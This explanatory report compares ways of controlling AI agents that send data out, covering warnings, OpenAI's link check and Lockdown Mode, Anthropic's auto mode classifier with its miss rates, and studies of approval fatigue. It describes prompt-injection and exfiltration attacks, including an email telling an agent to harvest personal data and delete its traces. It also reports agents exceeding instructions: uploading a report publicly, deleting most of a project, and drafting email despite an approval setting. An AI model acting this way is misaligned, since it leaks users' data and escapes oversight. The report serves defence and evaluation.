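They can also move the warning earlier. A policy tip works for people partly because people write slowly. Coeur tells its staff that the tip can take 30 to 60 seconds to appear after they enter the recipients, and an agent could send the email before then. But the account manager could get a warning when he gives the agent access to the customer file or schedules the overnight job, while he is at his desk and nothing has been sent. Because the agent hasn't yet chosen a recipient or an attachment, though, the warning can only be that the job might expose customer data,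 which he probably already knows.

Unattended runs are common enough to make this a serious gap. Help Net Security cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy EY of senior AI executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Among those whose organisations use AI agents, 85 per cent said that some of their systems act without real-time human involvement. The figure doesn't show how many of those systems' actions send data outside the organisation.

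Microsoft's own product for agents has no warning setting. Agent 365, its system for managing agents, can give an agent its own identity, much like an employee's account. For such agents, Microsoft lists only two DLP actions, block and audit, so an organisation that wants to let an email go out can only log it. Even that log can be missing, because a policy written for users and groups silently excludes agents, and an agent outside the policy doesn't appear in the DLP activity reports, according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls*. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) reports that Microsoft has announced DLP controls for agents that run on employees' own computers, but that most of the features announced at the same conference won't reach public preview until January 2027.

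Microsoft's remedy is to assign the agent's owner to receive alerts and review them regularly. The warning then reaches someone, but an owner who reads it after an overnight run can only correct the agent's instructions and tell the customers what happened.

Advocates of warnings can fairly point out that blocks have a similar problem in unattended runs. According to Microsoft, an Agent 365 agent is "unaware of the block action", so the owner has to watch for effects on later steps. If the software blocks the email to the supplier at midnight, the agent may go on to tell customers that their deliveries are arranged. The spreadsheet stays inside the organisation, but the account manager still needs an alert to learn that the supplier never got the addresses.

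## The case for automatic checks and fixed blocks

Gates and warnings both need a person to react, and nobody is there during an overnight job. A third position leaves most decisions to software and asks people only about the few it can't settle. Software can look up whether a web address or code repository is already public, and it tests the five-hundredth request the same way as the first. Some transfers, such as posting a password to an outside site, are so rarely legitimate that an organisation can block them without examining each one. With these checks and blocks, the user has fewer requests to judge and more time for each.

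The argument is strong when software can look up a factual answer, but weaker when the answer depends on what the user meant. For example, "Arrange the deliveries" plainly permits emailing the supplier, but software has to guess whether it also permits sending the customer spreadsheet.

OpenAI gives another reason to check what an agent sends as well as what it reads. The most effective prompt injections now resemble social engineering, so recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits how much the worker can refund.

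### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI gives two reasons why checking web requests against a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an untrusted one. A strict list also sets off false alarms about ordinary pages, which can train people to click through the prompts.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site:

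1. A crawler, which is a program that records web pages as a search engine does, builds an index of public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address on its own, the software looks for that address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another website or asks the user to confirm, with a warning that the address may include information from the conversation.

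An address that the crawler found independently of any conversation is unlikely to contain a user's private data. The address with Acme's renewal price would fail the check because the crawler could not have found it. A harmless delivery-tracking page would also fail if its address included the account manager's order number. The account manager, unlike the check, can tell these two addresses apart, so this is a good case to leave to a person. But if an address ends in a long string of random-looking characters, neither he nor the software can tell whether it contains private data.

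OpenAI uses the same mechanism for page visits in its Atlas browser and for searches in deep research. The company claims only that this prevents quiet leaks through the web address, and a page that passes the check may still contain false information or harmful instructions. OpenAI's post gives no figures for misses or false alarms.

### Blocks that remove the choice

A fixed block requires no judgement about the particular transmission. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. The setting closes many, but not all, of the routes by which injected instructions could get data out of ChatGPT, though the instructions can still reach the model.

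| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The user cannot approve network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off |
| Apps in personal and self-serve Business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
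| Apps in managed workspaces | Available if the administrator allows them |
| Codex | Network access unchanged |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |

The Canvas restriction removes an approval gate, so a tired user can't click through it. The exception for Codex matters most to companies with programmers, because a coding agent with internet access can still send data out while its user has Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI also warns that enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features may still pose a risk.

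Whether a user can turn the mode off depends on the account. A user with a personal account can turn it off for a single chat from a menu, so it is a mild block with override. In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns the mode through a role. The Lockdown role's restrictions override any app access granted by other roles until a workspace owner removes the employee from the Lockdown role, so for the employee the mode is a hard deny. The administrator still has to decide which apps to leave on, and OpenAI ranks app actions by risk to help.

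Such a block also stops legitimate work. In a personal account, Lockdown Mode would probably prevent the agent from emailing the supplier, even if the message contained only the addresses.

Microsoft Purview has a narrower block for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. According to Microsoft, an administrator chooses types of sensitive information, such as credit card or passport numbers, or defines new ones. If an employee's prompt contains one of them, Copilot doesn't search the web for that prompt but still answers from the organisation's own data where it can. Nobody has to approve anything. A stricter setting makes Copilot refuse the prompt.

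Purview checks only the text the employee types. A card number in the prompt triggers the block, but the same number in an uploaded spreadsheet doesn't. Acme's renewal price would also pass unless the administrator had defined a sensitive information type that covered it. The block also does nothing until an administrator sets up a policy. Microsoft's *DLP to safeguard sensitive data from external web search* (2026) lists the general release as scheduled for late May to late June 2026, although Microsoft's documentation labels the feature a preview.

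An organisation can also keep the data away from the agent. Claude Duet is an Anthropic agent that works in a user's connected accounts while the user is away. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), the user types passwords into a form that encrypts them and sends them directly to Duet's cloud browser, so the model never receives them and can't leak them. This works only for data that the agent can use without reading. An agent that arranges deliveries, for example, has to read the customers' addresses.

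For data that Duet does read, Anthropic combines several checks. It instructs Duet never to share credentials, full card numbers or government identification numbers, even when the user asks. Duet may share health and financial details only with the user's explicit consent, which the original instruction can provide. A separate classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information. If it blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. The account manager would then receive a draft without the order values. Microsoft's Agent 365 agents, by contrast, are not notified of a block. Anthropic acknowledges that, while Duet is in preview, these checks can let private details through or flag a harmless message.

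### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code's auto mode goes further, because it lets a model decide whether the user has authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of 25 March 2026, describes the process:

1. Claude Code allows harmless calls, such as reading or searching files, without consulting the classifier. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
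2. It sends most other calls to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage examines the same material and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If the second stage also objects, Claude Code blocks the call and tells Claude why, so that Claude can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a screen on which to ask, it ends the process.

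The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile text usually enters through them. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that received everything did worse on real cases where Claude had overstepped. A classifier that received only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

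This protection withholds some relevant facts from the classifier. If Claude opened the customer spreadsheet and attached it to an email, the classifier would receive the instruction about deliveries and the call that attaches the file, but not the columns Claude had read. Unless the file's name or the user's messages revealed the contents, the classifier would have little basis for flagging the order values.

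The classifier has better information about code pushes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. This matters because a push that is routine when it goes to a team's own private repository may be exfiltration when it goes to a public one. By default, the classifier trusts the repositories the user had set up when the session began. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that it doesn't trust repositories added during the session, so Claude can't create a trusted destination for itself.

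Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A filter for prompt injections would not have caught this, because nobody was attacking Claude.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration. A user who wants to send the data anyway must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This is a hard deny for Claude, although the user can change modes with a keystroke. The ban works only when the classifier recognises the send as exfiltration, unlike a rule that denies a named tool, which applies every time Claude calls that tool.

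### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic ran the first tests of auto mode itself and reported these results in March:

| Test material | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

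The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use. The first stage alone would block 850 of 10,000 harmless calls, while both stages together would block 40. But adding the second stage also roughly triples the share of exfiltration attempts that get through. An organisation that cares more about leaks than interruptions might prefer the first stage alone for outbound actions, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a setting.

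Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number" because it comes from real cases. There were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic has tried to fix this with better instructions but hasn't found a change whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

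The 5.7 per cent figure is more relevant to outbound actions, but it comes from attempts that Anthropic generated for the test. The miss rate may be different when agents leak data by accident.

Even the low rate of false alarms adds up over a session. If each harmless call has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode "is doing real work", but false alarms alone could account for that figure.

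Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts to exfiltrate data, into records of real coding work. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and rules for handling data. Apollo then tested auto mode on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before the changes, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught.

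Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These figures include the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on the second set is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases. Anthropic, which published the results, doesn't say who paid for the pilot. It warns against reading the 7 per cent as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

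Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because an average of only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer.

The same test gives somewhat better support for automatic reviewers in general. Of the attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent succeeded when it ran in Codex with full access, and 5.8 per cent succeeded with Codex's own automatic reviewer. The two Codex modes may also differ in how they restrict the agent, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

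### The comparison with manual approval

An automatic reviewer that misses 17 per cent of harmful actions may still be better than what it replaces. In its March post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, but many users don't. In its August post, it reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. In a study it commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked many more dangerous commands than people did.

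Anthropic has one comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of at least 7 out of 10. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

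The comparison isn't randomised. Auto mode was still a research preview in May and June, so people had to choose it. Those who did may have been more experienced than those who stayed with manual approval, or may have given Claude different work. The bias could also run the other way, if people picked auto mode for long and risky jobs they didn't want to supervise. If Anthropic assigned the mode at random, such differences would tend to even out.

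The way sessions were selected could also explain the difference between the modes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in either mode, and that the safety systems flag all 10. Suppose they flag 160 sessions in total in manual mode and 400 in auto mode, perhaps because a blocked action is itself a reason to flag a session. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would then be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.5 per cent in auto mode. These results would look almost the same as Anthropic's, even though the two modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report how many sessions it flagged in each mode and the total number of sessions in each.

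### Objections to automatic reviewers

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) object that users often can't see or control what a model decides on their behalf. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer with little transparency.

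Their clearest example comes from the Claude chatbot, where a user can set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft stays in the user's mailbox, so Claude hadn't sent any data out. But the approval gate failed, and a user who wanted to be asked every time had no other setting to choose.

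This criticism applies less to auto mode in Claude Code, which Michael and Roesner note that users can freely turn on or off. A user can also write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before it uses a particular tool, and the rule still applies in auto mode. The account manager could therefore approve every email himself and leave other actions to the classifier. Michael and Roesner found that the automatic reviewer in Codex applies to every tool in the session or to none.

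They also see a problem with rules that a vendor sets for all users. For instance, a product might block an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate someone who books through a small travel agency and be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number. Hard denies have the same weakness unless each organisation can adjust them.

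Michael and Roesner favour enforcement that always gives the same answer in the same circumstances. OpenAI's link check is close to this standard, because a given address is either in the index or not. Auto mode is further from it, because a model may classify two similar sends differently. Twelve of the 21 academic proposals enforce their rules predictably, but none combines this with both formally defined rules and little effort for the user.

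Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a model can't replace the user at all, for reasons that include these:

- Users' instructions are imprecise, and some of the missing information exists only in the user's head. A more capable model can't supply it.
- An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that reviews it.
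- A rule that the user writes, such as "only read files in this folder", needs no interpretation.

Auto mode's errors support the first point, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent. Anthropic partly addresses the second by never giving the classifier the web pages and files that could contain an attacker's instructions. The third is an argument for fixed rules where somebody can write them in advance, but such rules don't protect the spreadsheet unless the account manager foresees that the agent might attach it. Wang and colleagues accept that models can filter out clear cases and help people write rules, provided that people make the final decision.

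### From research proposal to default setting

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 59 papers and 21 agent products, with data up to April 2026, and found that most of the products relied on human approval. They report "zero production adoption" of risk-adaptive screening, in which software estimates the risk of each action and asks a person only about the risky ones. They conclude that companies have learned from experience to trust people more than models.

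The finding was already doubtful when it was published in May. The paper's appendix says that Codex approximates risk-adaptive screening, because it allows operations inside its sandbox and asks only about those that cross the boundary. It also lists Cursor, a code editor with an agent, as asking for approval of high-risk actions. Auto mode was also already in use, since Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview on 24 March, before the survey's data ended.

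Auto mode may not be risk-adaptive screening in the strict sense, because it blocks a risky action first and doesn't always ask the user. But Wang and colleagues also found no product that used a model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request, and that comparison is central to auto mode.

By the autumn, the finding was out of date. Anthropic released auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and administrators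 elsewhere can turn auto mode off.

This rollout weakens the argument from industry practice, but it doesn't show that auto mode is safe. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems. The safety data in its August post cover only Claude Code, where the classifier mostly reviews commands and code, so they don't show how often the classifier would stop an account manager's email with the wrong attachment in another Claude app.

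## Do approvers catch dangerous requests?

The case for replacing approvers with auto mode depends on how many harmful requests people catch. Two experiments from August 2026 measured this. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused about 14 per cent of dangerous commands. In the other, people with no software background refused about 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond their instructions. The experiments took place under very different conditions, which matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on an approval gate.

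### How scrutiny declines

Suppose the account manager's agent asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. He then sees a dangerous request about once every five weeks. In between, he approves roughly a thousand harmless ones, and each time the job continues. Refusing takes more effort, because the agent stops and he has to explain what was wrong or finish the step himself. When he does refuse, the request usually turns out to have been harmless.

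The requests also look alike. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A dangerous request may differ from the previous fifty only in a file name or a web address, so the approver has to read every request to the end to catch the difference. After a few weeks, clicking "approve" becomes a routine part of running the agent. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

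People use "approval fatigue" for several different things. One is habituation, a loss of attention through repetition, which can happen even to someone who doesn't trust the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. If habituation is the problem, an organisation should show fewer prompts or make the important ones look different.

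With automation bias, the account manager doesn't check because the agent is usually right and they expect it to be right again. Wu and colleagues also cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Most people who use agents are busy in this way, because they delegate a job in order to do something else. Varying how the prompts look would not help much with automation bias, but showing approvers examples of the agent's mistakes might.

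People can also skim requests on purpose, to save attention for those that need it. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey, in which 107 practitioners answered the questions about permission requests. About a third said they skim requests and a fifth said they approve by default. But 77 per cent said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent when a request is unexpected. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, because they relied on the sandbox to contain any damage.

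Skimming of this kind can be sensible. An approver who spends two seconds on a file search and a minute on an email with an attachment will probably catch more than one who spends ten seconds on each. But this works only if he can recognise a risky request at a glance, and the survey's question about extra care didn't cover sending data out. Skimming can also be sensible for the approver but bad for his employer, because reading takes up his own time, while the loss from a leaked spreadsheet falls on the company and its customers.

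A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because respondents were assessing themselves. All three causes would produce this decline, so we can't tell them apart from this figure.

Usage data suggest that at least some of the change is deliberate. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, published by The Decoder, reports Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they have stopped approving each step and now watch the work and step in when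 something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise a long edit, which the user can stop and undo, but a poor way to supervise an email, which the agent sends in a single step that the user has no chance to interrupt.

Research on code review shows a similar drift, although reviewing code differs from approving an action. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

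Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers would also comment less if they found fewer faults. All four agents in the main comparison received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. The data therefore show that reviewers changed their behaviour, but don't show whether they became too lenient.

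### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic ran a coding study in which it inserted a dangerous request itself. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

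The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked, and refused 6 that it allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
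| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An organisation could use both, with a person checking whatever auto mode lets through. In this experiment, this would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so people and the model apparently found some of the same commands hard to recognise.

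The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in agents' permission prompts, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the researchers chose the moment for the swap or how many testers were in each group. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop would come from a change in who was answering rather than from fatigue.

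Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands. Early in a session, before the prompts had piled up, they approved about 83 per cent of them. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts in their own work, didn't understand the command, or didn't care what happened to a codebase that wasn't theirs. Breaks and shorter sessions could at best bring the share of dangerous commands they rejected back to about 17 per cent.

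Reducing the number of prompts has the same limit. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cuts prompts by 84 per cent, which would turn 50 prompts into 8. That would save a lot of time, but judging by the testers' results early in a session, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands among those 8.

### How far the result can be trusted

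Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, and it published this study in the post that announced auto mode as the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so an outsider can't judge how obvious they were or whether a classifier could spot them more easily than a person could. It's also unclear who the testers were. The post describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the chart's caption, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on *Simon Willison's Weblog*. The difference matters because testers who couldn't read shell commands would have had little chance of refusing the dangerous ones.

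The testers weren't working on their own projects either. A person who approves a dangerous command in a test environment loses nothing, and may correctly assume the environment is disposable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People would presumably be more careful with their own files or their employer's customer data. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating their work, which also tends to make people more careful.

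Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless calls in Anthropic's separate test in March, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain its 89 per cent catch rate, but false-alarm rates from the same sessions would have settled the matter.

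The experiment's main limit for outbound actions is that it used coding commands in general. A command that sends data out can look like routine work, while one that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone who can read it. Willison describes a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The supposed download program actually sends out all the data it can reach. A person would see an ordinary setup step, and Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop it either. Both catch rates could therefore be lower for disguised leaks than for the commands in the experiment.

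Willison nevertheless accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, though he points out that it would have let 11 per cent of the commands through. The gap is large enough to support his view, because even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would catch only 41 per cent.

### An experiment in which people did better

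In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 people, who had to approve or refuse every action, refused 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the goals and only about 6 per cent of the necessary ones.

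Approval rates varied widely by action. Of the 34 people, 27 refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, while 30 let it call the airport to confirm the flight. The public post is the closest of these actions to a data leak, and people refused it more often than any other unrequested action.

This result is much better than the one from Anthropic's testers, for several possible reasons:

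- More than a third of the actions deserved refusal, compared with one command in an entire coding session.
- There were only 18 requests.
- The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants didn't have to interpret a command.
- Participants had just read what the agent was supposed to do.

The experiments differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference helped. Most of the unrequested actions were also mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and some people may have approved an action because they wanted it.

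Yan's second group was a small test of whether removing harmless prompts makes people more attentive. For these 44 people, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and left them to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, so most of the prompts they saw deserved refusal. They refused 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts. A session of about 11 minutes may be too short to cause much fatigue, so removing prompts could still help over a working week. But the participants may also have assumed that the model had already dealt with anything serious, and that effect would persist over longer use.

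### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic also takes the 97 per cent approval rate in everyday use as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex, and says that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. In March it had put the approval rate at 93 per cent. Press coverage of the announcement treated the 97 per cent figure as proof that people had stopped reading.

The approval rate alone can't prove that, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly everything is safe. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous.

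| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the dangerous ones | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reads closely, and also refuses when he wants a different approach | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Barely reads, but refuses when the agent annoys him | 1 | 299 | 97% |

The perfect reviewer approves more often than Claude Code's users do. The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches ten times as many dangerous requests as the other.

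A 97 per cent approval rate would be evidence of poor reviewing only if clearly more than 3 per cent of requests deserved refusal. If 5 per cent did, for example, users could be catching at most three-fifths of them. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also ambiguous, since users may have become less careful or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands.

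Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was lowest, at 21 per cent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files. It was highest, at 36 per cent, for access to the internet, external APIs and connected tools, which are the channels through which an agent can send data out. Yet 68 per cent of the developers were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets.

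Developers who review code carefully were not much more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61 per cent often approve some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. These developers focus on the code, and a command that posts a file to an outside server may leave no trace there.

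Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review than those who knew of none (70 versus 43 per cent). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types. A training course about data leaks is therefore unlikely to help much with fatigue.

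The survey responses are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues didn't aim for a representative sample. Approving internet access without close review can be reasonable if the agent is only looking up documentation. The survey shows which kinds of request people say they approve without close review, but it didn't measure how many dangerous requests they miss as a result.

### Switching the prompts off

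Approvers who tire of the prompts can also turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without them, and Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have used the mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users have written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and Anthropic warns that many of these rules are broad enough to let almost any code run.

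These habits reduce the protection a gate gives across an organisation. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and people catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in the rest, the overall catch rate is about 10 per cent. This assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session, which may be wrong. Some people turn prompts off only in disposable environments that contain nothing worth stealing, which is reasonable.

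In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for settings that allow every action without asking. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, cover 13 products, and include wiped drives, deleted home directories and leaked passwords. Zhong and colleagues identified automatic approval as a cause in 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

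In one case, a user of the code editor Cursor made the reasonable decision to turn off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated damage, so the 80 reports can't be counted as 80 cases of serious harm. People also report dramatic failures more readily than harmless sessions, and nobody knows how many sessions the reports were drawn from.

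Without that number, the study can't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than prompting. The 80 reports are 28 per cent of the total, close to the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. If both figures described the same population, their similarity would suggest that automatic approval adds little risk, but the reports cover many products over two years. The reports do show that people turn prompts off and that some of them lose data afterwards. An organisation that relies on a gate should therefore check whether its employees can disable it.

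### Testing an organisation's own approvers

An organisation can learn more about its approval gate by testing it than by relying on figures from either experiment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting harmless requests that contain a material error and checking whether reviewers notice, with software that blocks the test action before it takes effect. It treats the result as part of the evidence for how independently an agent operates. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent has less supervision than the policy states.

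To test the account manager, the organisation might plant a request to email the full customer spreadsheet to a supplier he has never dealt with. A few such tests won't measure one person's catch rate precisely. If he catches 3 out of 20, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent, so the organisation would have to pool results from many approvers. It would also have to plant requests sparingly. If one request in 50 is a test, while only one in 1,000 is really dangerous, approvers will be more alert than usual and the tests will overstate how often they catch dangerous requests.

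The same guidance recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a request. A one-second approval of an email with a forty-column attachment shows that nobody read it, but a long delay doesn't confirm that the approver read the request. Among the code reviewers Yu and colleagues studied, the median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, probably only because requests waited longer in the queue. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments over the same period.

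## Does stopping people work better than informing them?

If approvers read so little, an organisation might try a warning they can't ignore. A dialog that covers the screen until someone clicks "OK" interrupts the user, but it doesn't necessarily hold the agent's action. One recent experiment compared warnings that interrupt people with warnings that don't. Hospital ordering systems can go further by refusing a doctor's order, and researchers have measured the effects of these refusals.

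### An experiment with three warnings

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often people notice that an attacker has taken control of their agent. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI frequently or every day. With an agent's help, each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job applicant, comparing fares or answering emails. Every task contained an attack. In the email task, a message from the attacker contained instructions for the agent to collect personal information from other emails, send it back in a reply, and then delete both the message and the reply.

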